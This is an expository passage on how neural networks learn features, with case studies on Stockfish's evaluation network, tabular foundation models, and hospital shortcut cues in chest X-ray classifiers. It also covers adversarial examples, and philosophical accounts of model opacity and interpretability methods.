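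Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, studied what happens after a network passes such a threshold. They trained networks with one hidden layer by gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise, and described the distribution of weights after long training. Their first model replaced the influence of all other units on each unit with an average. It predicted fairly well how much data a network needs before its weights turn towards the target, but badly underestimated how fast errors fall after that.

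They attribute the shortfall to a feedback loop visible in the update rule. All units share the same residual, but a unit that starts slightly better aligned gets a larger push, which aligns it further and makes the next push larger still. As that unit improves the output, the residual shrinks for every unit, and weight decay comes to dominate in the ones that lag behind. In their experiments, a few units ended up strongly aligned with the target while most stayed near their random starting values.

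To capture this, Göring and colleagues gave each input its own adjustable weight scale, so that the weights on relevant inputs could grow at the expense of the rest. The revised model closely matched the error curves of real training runs. This is good evidence that selection among inputs matters, but the model describes only the end state, and the feedback loop is their explanation of how networks get there. The model also has only one hidden layer, whereas units in the later layers of a deep network select among features that training is still changing.

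## How much developer-specified features still add

Training can find useful features, and developers have mostly stopped writing their own for image recognition. Stockfish's programmers replaced their expert-written chess formulas with a neural network, but later began designing new features for that network. For tables of data, how much developer-written features help depends on the model and probably on the size of the table.

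### Photographs

Before 2012, programs that recognised objects in photographs usually started from hand-designed descriptors, which are lists of numbers that summarise part of an image. The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) picks out distinctive points, lays a grid of 16 cells over the area around each one, and measures how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each cell, giving 128 numbers per point. Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) apply a similar measurement to cells covering the whole image. Training only fitted a classifier to these descriptors.

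The deep network that sharply cut the ImageNet error rate in 2012 took pixels as its input, while the runner-up relied on hand-designed descriptors. Smerity's *In deep learning, architecture engineering is the new feature engineering* points out that the filters in the winning network's first layer look a lot like Gabor filters, the striped patterns that engineers had long used to detect edges and textures. So training partly reproduced a formula that people already had. The later layers responded to more specific patterns and objects, which were much harder to describe with good formulas.

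### Stockfish drops its experts' formulas

Stockfish is a chess engine stronger than any human player. Its developers test changes by having versions of the program play each other tens of thousands of times. The program searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020, it calculated these scores using formulas that experts wrote based on chess concepts such as king safety and pawn structure.

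In August 2020, the Stockfish developers added a small neural network that computes the value from basic inputs. They trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions. With the rest of the engine unchanged, the network beat the experts' formulas by 93 Elo in 60,000 fast games and by 89 Elo in 40,000 games with more time and processor threads. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64% of the available points, with a draw counting as half.)

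The old evaluation stayed in the program, unchanged, for another three years. By the end, Stockfish used it only when one side had a nearly winning material advantage, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. The developers deleted it in the summer of 2023. According to their note on the change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, it made up roughly 25% of the code. In three matches of 100,000 games each, Stockfish was about 2 Elo weaker without it.

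That small figure compares the network alone with the network plus a rarely used fallback. The experts' evaluation by itself was about 250 Elo weaker than the modern network, according to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*. The gap had grown since 2020 because the developers kept improving the network and left the old code alone. They had also hoped to get ideas for further network inputs from the old code, but wrote in the 2023 note that this "did not materialize".

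### People choose the inputs again

Developers had already built some structure into the network's "basic" inputs. The obvious encoding of a chess position has 768 yes-or-no inputs, one for each kind of piece on each square. According to Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*, the early network instead had up to 40,960 inputs, each recording whether a king was on one particular square and another piece on a second. At most 30 of these are "yes" for either king, since the board never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program can update the first layer with little computation instead of recalculating it from scratch.

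In November 2025, the developers added Threat Inputs. Each one concerns a pair of pieces on particular squares and is "yes" when the first piece attacks the square of the second. The developers' description, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), credits earlier versions in other engines and mentions more than half a year of work. In 73,728 games on ARM processors, the network with Threat Inputs beat its predecessor by 13.9 ± 1.9 Elo. In three other tests, each with more thinking time than the last, the gains calculated from wins and losses were about 2, 4 and 7 Elo. These estimates are rough because the tests stop once the evidence is strong enough. The rise would make sense if the new inputs slow the program down, because lost speed usually hurts more when time is short.

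Stockfish 18, the 2026 release that introduced Threat Inputs to most users, gained up to 46 Elo over Stockfish 17. That gain includes the effect of many other changes, including changes to the search, so Threat Inputs can't be credited with all of it. Stockfish 17 had also gained up to 46 Elo over its predecessor, without Threat Inputs.

Developers have kept editing the list of inputs since then. In February 2026 they removed the features for attacks on kings, which saved 13 MB, and the smaller network passed tests designed to detect a loss of strength (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026). In April they added features for pawns blocked by other pawns (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, 2026). Stockfish 19, released in September, drops more threat features as redundant and adds others for pairs of pawns. It is up to 44 Elo stronger than Stockfish 18, but this figure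 again covers the whole release, not just the changes to the features.

A network could in principle work out attacks from the positions of the pieces, but an attack depends on a combination of inputs, like the product x₁·x₂ in the loan example. For a bishop or rook, it also depends on whether the squares in between are empty. Stockfish relies on speed and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, so its network has to be small. The most likely explanation for the gain is that ordinary code can identify attacks with less computation than a few extra hidden units could.

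Threat Inputs also leave more to training than the old evaluation did. Experts used to decide which concepts mattered and how to turn them into a value. A threat feature only records that, for example, a knight on one square attacks a rook on another, and training determines how that affects the evaluation.

Better input features can also help chess programs modelled on AlphaZero, a system that learned by playing against itself. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) found that improving these features helped more than switching to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

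### Which formulas a model can build for itself

A supplied feature should help most when the model would struggle to build it. To test this, Heaton generated ten datasets in which a known formula computes the label from the inputs. If a model can reproduce the label, developers don't need to supply that formula as a feature. Heaton tested neural networks, support vector machines, and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forests and gradient boosting). Heaton ran each model five times, kept the best run, and counted a mean squared error above 0.05 as a failure.

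| Formula for the label | Neural network | Support vector machine | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, square, square root or polynomial of one input | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Difference, x₁ − x₂ | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Count of ones among 50 inputs | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Ratio, x₁/x₂ | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Distance between the roots of a quadratic equation | pass | fail | pass | pass |
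| Ratio of differences, (x₁ − x₂)/(x₃ − x₄) | fail | fail | fail | fail |

So a developer using a random forest should consider supplying counts, while one using a neural network should consider ratios such as debt divided by income. In a later version of the test, published in Predictive Analytics and Futurism (2018), Heaton left out generalized linear models because they cannot build interactions between inputs on their own.

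The fixed pass mark makes some of these results less informative. The tenth formula, 1/(5x + 8x²) with x between 1 and 10, never exceeds 0.08, so a model that always output zero would pass. In the ratio of differences, the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero, which makes some labels enormous and failure almost certain. The results for counts and plain ratios are more believable, but Heaton spent little time tuning the models, and a better-tuned network might learn the ratio.

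### Fewer gains for newer tabular models

Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train once on a very large number of tables. A user gives the network the labelled rows of a new table along with the rows that need predictions, and the network produces the predictions without changing its weights. TabPFN and TabICL are the two best-known families. Their earlier training might make many hand-written features unnecessary, because it included tables based on many different formulas.

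In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 model versions. Seven predicted categories (TabPFN v1, v2, v2.5, v2.6 and v3, and TabICL v1 and v2), and the other five predicted numbers (regression). The 13 datasets were small, with 748 to 1,538 rows. The researchers tried 26 feature-engineering conditions, including rescaling numbers, sorting them into bins, combining columns and dropping columns, although some applied only to tables with suitable columns. They split each dataset into training and test rows in 30 different ways and compared the model's score with and without each transformation on every split.

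The gain from a transformation on one dataset is the median of those 30 differences. The typical gain on that dataset is the median across transformations, and the best gain is the maximum. For each version, Wu and colleagues then took the median across datasets. Best gains fell in all three comparisons:

| Comparison | Median best gain, first version | Median best gain, last version | Datasets where the best gain fell |
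|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 to v3, categories | 1.21 macro-F1 points | 0.25 points | 5 of 8 |
| TabICL v1 to v2, categories | 0.73 macro-F1 points | 0.10 points | 6 of 8 |
| TabPFN v2 to v3, numbers | 2.06% less error | 0.19% less error | 4 of 5 |

Macro-F1 is an accuracy score out of 100 that gives every category equal weight, however rare it is. The typical gain was not positive for any version. Each of the three declines had a p-value of about 0.02. After the stricter of two corrections for running several tests, the p-value was 0.0502, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the evidence for a general decline is decent but not overwhelming.

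The best gain is an upper bound on what someone could get by picking one of the 26 conditions, because the winner is chosen using the test results. A developer has to choose before seeing those results and will sometimes choose badly. Luck also inflates the best gain. If no transformation had any effect, and the measured gains were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the largest of 26 would still average about 0.4 points. Part of the decline could therefore come from newer models giving steadier predictions. The bound doesn't cover formulas outside the 26, such as a ratio that only a specialist would think of.

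The clearest example is a table of noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. The best set of added features cut the error of TabPFN v2.5 from 1.13 to 1.02. TabPFN v3 had an error of 1.01 without added features, and the best transformation only reduced that to 1.00. But sorting the numbers into bins of equal width raised v3's error to 3.53, presumably because it threw away detail that the model needed.

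Wu and colleagues kept each model's built-in preprocessing even when testing "without feature engineering." *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes software that rescales columns, limits extreme values, and, for some of its predictions, adds columns made from weighted sums of the old ones. Wu and colleagues therefore measured what further features add to a pipeline that already contained some. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a newer model that no longer relies on these transformations, which its developers attribute to a better encoding of each table cell.

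### Why another study found gains

Three months earlier, *TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) had reported much better results for feature engineering. Their program, also called TabPrep, generates features for three patterns they thought models often miss. It combines numerical columns arithmetically, starting with division because they expected ratios to be hardest to learn. It compares values within groups, for example an applicant's income with the average for the same occupation. It also looks for numbers that behave like categories, as parts of a date often do.

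They added TabPrep to four models, including TabPFN v2.5 and LightGBM, a widely used gradient boosting program. At least one of the four models with TabPrep beat the best of 25 existing models on 24 of the 51 datasets in the TabArena benchmark. The count fell to 19 when they added two newer foundation models to the comparison. TabPFN v2.5 with TabPrep outperformed both newer models on average across the benchmark.

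Wu and colleagues included six variants of TabPrep among their 26 conditions, and these mostly made the latest models' predictions worse. With TabPFN v3, the median effect on classification tasks was a loss of 1.47 macro-F1 points, and only 11 of 48 dataset-variant combinations showed a gain. Differences in design probably explain most of the disagreement.

Tschalzev and colleagues made the features optional. They tried up to 200 configurations of a model, included TabPrep in a quarter of them, and used the training data to select and combine configurations, so harmful features could be left out. Wu and colleagues applied each transformation to a model with default settings, whether or not it helped. This measures the effect of the transformation itself more cleanly, but a careful developer would not use it that way.

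The models and tables differed too. TabPFN v2.5 is the version that gained about 10% on the wing-noise data, where v2.6 and v3 each gained less than 1%. The TabArena datasets include 15 with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, and TabPrep's nonlinear models gained more on those than on the full benchmark. Wu and colleagues argue that hand-written features have the best chance to help on small tables, because the data alone provide little information. Tschalzev and colleagues argue the opposite, because with more rows a model can identify which of the many new columns are useful and is less likely to overfit. Their argument seems stronger for a program that may add over 2,000 columns.

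The evidence suggests that generic features add little to the newest foundation models on small tables but still help tree-based models and older foundation models, especially on larger tables. Neither study tested TabPrep as a tuned option with TabPFN v3 on large tables, so its effect there is still uncertain. Many people also have good reasons to use other kinds of model. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found no dominant family when it compared trees and ordinary neural networks on 3,030 datasets, and a foundation model on the 1,815 of those within its size limits.

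### What developers decide without writing features

Developers who write no feature formulas still choose the inputs, and no training procedure can recover an applicant's income from a table in which nothing depends on it. They also choose the training data, which is another way to add human knowledge. Tschalzev and colleagues found that TabPFN v2.5 did poorly on categorical columns with many different values, probably because the artificial tables it was trained on lacked such columns. *TabPFN-3.5* describes how developers added more of these columns to the tables to fix a weakness that others might have handled by writing a feature.

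Extra data can also help when supplied to a model as it makes predictions. Wu and colleagues added compatible rows from a separate University of Bristol study of wing noise to the labelled rows they gave the models. TabPFN's predictions improved both with and without engineered features. In two other subjects, where the additional data matched the original less well, the effects were smaller or depended on which features the model received.

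The training objective also affects which features a network learns. The Stockfish developers trained their latest network on hundreds of billions of positions with values from Leela, another chess network. Training rewards the network for matching those values, so it learns features that help predict them. The developers find out only afterwards whether the network wins games.

The developer's choice of architecture can go further and fix part of the form of every learned feature. Convolution, a standard operation in image networks, is the best-known example. Suppose the image has 100 × 100 grey pixels. An ordinary hidden unit has a weight for every pixel, or 10,000 in all. A convolutional unit looks only at a small patch, say 5 × 5 pixels, and the network repeats the same calculation at every position:

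activation at (i, j) = s(Σᵤ Σᵥ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v) + b)

where u and v run from 0 to 4. There are 9,216 positions for the patch. Separate ordinary units for all of them would need about 92 million weights, while the convolution needs 25, plus the constant b. The developer has in effect set every weight outside the patch to zero and required the remaining weights to be identical everywhere. Training sets the 25 numbers. If they come to detect a vertical edge in one corner, they detect it in all the others too, even if no training image had an edge there.

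Smerity argues that using convolution is a form of feature engineering. The developer, rather than the network, decides that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in an image. The second assumption can be wrong. A small map in the corner of a video game screen needs different treatment from the main view, but a convolution applies the same weights to both. A network with ordinary units could in principle learn to ignore distant pixels, although Smerity expects that to take far more data. Smerity also mentions one experiment in which an evolutionary search rediscovered something close to convolution on very simple datasets.

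The argument is right that architecture contains human knowledge about the task. In chess, architecture can even do a similar job to Threat Inputs. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer with a better way to represent positions on the board, which outperformed AlphaZero with an eighth of the computation. Monroe and Chalmers concluded that such specialised changes can largely remove the need for bigger models.

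A developer can read from the code that a convolutional unit covers 25 pixels and repeats across the image, but whether it detects edges, fur or something nobody has a word for depends on the trained weights, so calling convolution a hard-coded feature goes too far. If someone swapped the labels in the training data, SIFT would compute the same 128 numbers at each point, while the unit's 25 weights could end up completely different. The same architecture can be used for dog breeds and for X-rays.

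## Why learned features have to be inferred

People have to study a trained network to infer what a learned feature measures if three premises hold. The first is that no document or line of code records what the feature measures. The second is that knowing every weight in the network is not enough to determine it. The third is that it may not match what the developer had in mind.

### Nothing in the code names the feature

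In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) points out that developers choose a network's architecture, learning algorithm and training data, but typically do not decide the final values of its weights. No line of the code therefore specifies what a given neuron measures.

Some parts of a network do have names. If people labelled the training X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the output is called "pneumonia". A developer can also train a hidden neuron to match a labelled quantity by adding that neuron's error to the loss. In both cases, the name describes the labels used in training. The neuron may compute something different on new inputs, so people still have to study the trained network to find out what it computes.

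### Different weights can give the same function

A saved network lists every weight, so one might hope to find its features there. But many different lists of weights produce exactly the same output on every input. Take the earlier two-neuron network that checks whether an applicant's claimed type of work (x₁) agrees with their bank deposits (x₂):

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

Of the four possible input pairs, the first neuron responds only to (+1, +1) and the second only to (−1, −1). Swapping the neurons along with their weights doesn't change the network's output, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways.

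Rescaling a neuron changes nothing either. For any positive number c, max(0, c·z) equals c·max(0, z), so one can multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its output weight by 10:

f(x) = 0.1·max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

The first neuron's activation on (1, 1) is now 20 instead of 2. Its output weight is a tenth of the other neuron's, but the neuron matters as much as before. A small output weight is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is unimportant.

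Reordering and rescaling are fairly harmless, since each neuron still responds to the same inputs. Rotation is more troublesome. Suppose a layer has no nonlinear function, its two neurons compute h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output is 3h₁ + 4h₂. Now replace the neurons with

g₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

g₂ = −0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂

and make the output 5g₁. Since 5g₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the function is the same. In the original network, each neuron measures one input and both affect the output. In the new one, the first neuron measures a mixture and does all the work, while the second has no effect.

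Rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged, so (Ra)·(RWx) = a·(Wx) for any rotation R, where x is the input, W holds the incoming weights and a holds the output weights. In a purely linear layer, then, what "neuron 1" measures depends on where training happened to start, and the network would work equally well if its neurons measured other mixtures of the inputs.

A rectifier removes this freedom. If we apply max(0, z) to each neuron in the example, the original network maps the input (1, −1) to 3·1 + 4·0 = 3. In the rotated network, g₁ = −0.2, which the rectifier turns into 0, so the output is 0. The rectifier acts on each neuron separately, so it matters which quantity each neuron holds. Reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors are the only invertible linear changes that always give the same result whether applied before or after the rectifier.

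This gives single neurons a special status, because the network's computation operates on them one at a time. That is one reason to try interpreting them individually, although a neuron could still respond to several unrelated things.

### The equations are known, so what is missing?

Anyone with a neural network's file can inspect all its equations and weights and carry out the computation. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accepts that networks are "fully transparent" in this mathematical sense. But people usually lack an interpretation that connects the numbers to the things the inputs depict.

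The two-neuron network is readable because it has only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and somebody explained what they mean. An image network's inputs are the brightness of individual pixels, and its later neurons take their inputs from earlier neurons whose meaning nobody has explained.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, compare two ways of checking a mathematical claim by computer. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a program that checked 1,834 networks of points and lines. They could say at each moment which case the program was checking and by what rule. The second way uses a hypothetical neural network that learned to sort such cases from examples and has never made a mistake. Its developers could print every weight, but generally could not say what method it was using. Duede and Davey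 say that being able to see the weights makes the network transparent only in a "numerically trivial sense". They regard the training procedure as transparent, and note that students often program it in their first course.

The objection is still partly right. The weights fix what every feature computes, and nothing is hidden from an analyst, who can run the network on any input and change any number inside it. This is far better access than a neuroscientist has to a brain. The difficulty is interpreting those numbers.

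### Hospital cues in pneumonia detection

Training sometimes produces features a developer would expect, such as filters that detect edges in photographs or the outline of a pair of glasses. But any feature that helps predict the labels can reduce the loss, including features the developer never considered.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

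They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each training hospital separately, with 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. This suggests that the network relied partly on recognizing the hospital, which helps only when the test mixes hospitals. Ranking the mixed images by hospital alone gives 0.861.

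A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but there were others. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

This shows that the information is available, but not that a pneumonia network uses it. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

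| Pneumonia rate in the set | AUC, new images from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the networks did better on images from the hospitals they were trained on and worse on images from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the last column is imprecise. Still, this is strong evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the researchers changed little else.

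They also found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Later work has found similar cues in newer models. Pathology foundation models are large networks that turn images of tissue into lists of activations for other programs to use. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that these lists cluster by medical centre more strongly than by tissue or cancer type, and that cancer type outweighed the centre in only one model. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for nine of ten models. *Medical foundation models converge less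 under label supervision* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used only a model's activations to pick the right scanner manufacturer out of 15 for 85.7% of chest X-rays.

Some unintended cues exist in every hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes chest drains as a typical shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung, because doctors insert a drain to treat one. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a model relied on "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones. A network that detects drains may do well in tests at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

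A classifier's performance can fall or rise at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network on NIH images. Its average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but, on a different set of findings, rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi, probably because the labels there were cleaner. The cut-off for raising an alarm transferred much less well. At Stanford, the share of patients with fluid in the lungs that the network detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

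### Race in X-rays

Hospital cues are at least easy to understand once found. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including in tests at other hospitals.

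Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue but could not isolate any image feature that explained the result. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease labels with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. In most cases a network could predict race from only one ninth of the image. It also did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

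Other researchers suspect that the networks detect differences in how hospitals take the images. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors such as image acquisition. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in artificial intelligence* found that networks could still predict race from heart scans with the heart removed, probably by using fat under the skin and image artefacts. Gichoya and colleagues had also tested for such differences, but their networks could still predict race in images from a single hospital and a single type of equipment, and it is still not known which cues the networks use.

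Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their experiments don't establish their conclusion that medical models "appear to make use of this capability". A network trained to find disease may not use it. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from its activations. The classifier's AUC was only 0.64. They also cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks contained about as much information on race as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that diagnostic training added little of this information.

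*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) predicted race from the activations of three other medical models, with AUCs of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78. But how strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics barely correlated with that patient's vulnerability to leakage (at most 0.035 on the main dataset).

### Patterns that people cannot see

Altering an image too slightly for people to notice can change a network's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that such "adversarial examples" exist because networks rely on real patterns that people can't see.

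Let each image x have a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let a feature f turn the image into a number. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst small change to every image. Useful features that fail this test are called non-robust, and nothing in ordinary training discourages a network from using them.

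To show that such features exist, the researchers took a training set of photographs and chose a new class for each one, say "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They changed the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person it still looked like a dog. Then they trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled photographs, and it classified untouched ones with good accuracy. It could only have learned to do this from the tiny changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

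In a harsher version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog image got the same wrong label. A network that learned only from the visible content would then misclassify every normal photograph. The trained network still learned enough from the invisible patterns to classify many of them correctly.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced these results but found that they don't explain all adversarial examples. The researchers checked whether each altered image also affected four other networks, trained the same way from different seeds. Many of the weakest alterations fooled only the original network. When the researchers randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images built to fool one network alone, the network labelled 85.7% of them correctly again, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial images. So some adversarial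 examples use patterns in the data, while others are accidents of a single training run. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, in which features interfere because they share neurons.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Features that developers did not intend can also be better than what people already had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from the self-taught system AlphaZero. They used example positions to teach these concepts to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving positions of that kind.

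The study had only four players, and their better solutions don't prove that they now think about the positions as AlphaZero does. But the results are evidence against the idea that learned features are generally beyond human understanding. They also show that developers could miss features a chess network has learned if they assumed it must be computing king safety and pawn structure.

### What philosophers make of opacity

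The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a system as opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts one would cite to explain what it does. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, traces how Humphreys extended this idea to "representational opacity" in neural networks. People design the architecture, but the computer constructs the internal representations. A feature may involve many neurons, each of which may take part in many features. Humphreys suggested that some of these representations might refer to aspects of the world that people cannot interpret, and he worried that humans could lose control of science.

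In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist who picks cortical thickness as a feature of brain scans can justify the choice to colleagues by the standards of the field. When training produces the feature instead, it is difficult to tell how the feature came about or whether it reflects anything psychiatrists care about.

Even so, Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops need to understand what is inside a model, but those who only want to sort tumours into types can instead check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements. Scientists also define the problem, choose the data, and decide whether false alarms or missed cases matter more. Ratti concedes that opaque models may push a field towards prediction and away from explanation.

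The pneumonia study supports both sides. Testing in Indiana exposed the problem without anyone interpreting a neuron, as Ratti would expect. But the same network scored very well on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and a network that detects chest drains could pass tests at other hospitals too. Developers benefit from controlling a network's goals and data, but they can do so without knowing what the network measures.

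Zednik argues that a system's opacity depends on what a person needs to know about it. A bank teller using a loan-risk system needs to know what to type in and what the score means. An engineer who has to fix the system needs to know which internal quantities connect the inputs to the score. These quantities are often patterns across many weights, which Zednik considers more useful for explaining behaviour than the individual weight values. People who repair or audit a network therefore often need to know its features, though not everyone who uses one does.

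It is hard to work out the features in advance from the data and the training procedure. Stein and Raidl (2026) help explain why in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns the finished function encodes, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights change during training. Small differences in the starting weights or the data can grow, and each update affects the next, so even someone who can watch every step may be unable to explain the result. They think some of this opacity may be impossible to remove.

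Somebody could discover that a neuron detects metal tokens without knowing why training produced that neuron. Studying the finished network is therefore usually a better way to find out what a feature measures than studying how it was trained.

### Importance scores answer a different question

Popular tools for explaining a network score how much each input mattered. Sometimes those scores are enough. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The mathematicians measured how the loss responded to each input, found the three that mattered most, and used them to formulate a conjecture. The conjecture had to be proved separately, so they didn't need to know what the hidden neurons measured. The method worked well because the inputs already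 had names and meanings.

For an image, the inputs are pixels, and a saliency map colours each pixel or region by its influence on the prediction. *RoentMod* explains that the measure of influence is typically a gradient, meaning how much the output would change if the pixel changed. Another measure is the Shapley value, which is an input's average effect on the prediction when the inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order.

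The loan example shows what such scores leave out. Suppose one model computes x₁·x₂, which is +1 when the claim and the deposits agree, and another computes the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. Consider an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, drawn from a population in which all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common.

For the product, adding either input first leaves the expected output at 0, because the other input is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Adding the second input raises it to 1. Each input comes second in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. For the average, each input adds ½ in either order, so the Shapley values are the same. Yet the models compute different functions, and for an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = −1, the product is 1 while the average is −1.

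Comparing many applicants would distinguish these two models, but no number of Shapley values for the inputs can reveal which hidden features a network uses. These values depend only on the network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function with different neurons always have identical Shapley values.

Importance scores can help find a localised cue, as they did with the metal tokens, but they are less useful when the cue is spread across the image. Gichoya and colleagues found no region that consistently explained the predictions of race. When they covered the areas that saliency maps highlighted, the models still predicted race with AUCs of at least 0.67.

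Chapagai and colleagues tested whether such maps can at least help detect a network's mistakes. They examined 303,768 decisions from each of two networks. For 57.5% of findings in a set of Stanford X-rays, the highest point of the better network's map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. When radiologists marked a single point themselves, it fell inside the area for 88.8%. The researchers also measured how much of each map's weight fell on the chest. Combining this measure with the network's confidence barely improved error detection at any site, and made it worse for one network in Hanoi. The study tested error detection, not feature identification, but a doctor who trusts a prediction because the map highlights the lungs is relying on weak evidence.

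### Four kinds of evidence

To find out what a hidden feature measures, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it most. For the "wiring" concept, these were X-rays showing wires and leads from medical devices. Such examples are easy to gather but can mislead, because patients with wires are also sicker and many are lying in bed, so the X-rays may have more in common than wires. Researchers can better test the name by looking for X-rays that show wires but don't activate the feature, or that activate it without showing wires.

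Researchers can also check whether a property is decodable, meaning that a small model called a probe can predict it from the network's activations. Sutariya and Petersen used a probe to test whether race was decodable. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Comparing the result with one from a network trained for an unrelated task, as in the work Sutariya and Petersen cite, helps separate what training added from what almost any image network would contain.

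An intervention tests whether a network uses a feature by changing an activation or a weight and observing the output. If we force the first neuron of the earlier two-neuron network to zero, the output on (1, 1) falls from 1 to −1, while the outputs on the other three inputs stay the same. On these four inputs, the network therefore needs this neuron only to detect that both values are positive.

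Zech and colleagues instead changed the training data, which showed that the networks used the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue, but not which neurons were responsible. Interventions inside a large network can also mislead. Setting an activation to a value it never normally takes may disrupt later layers in ways largely unrelated to the feature. Removing a neuron may have no visible effect if another neuron serves the same function.

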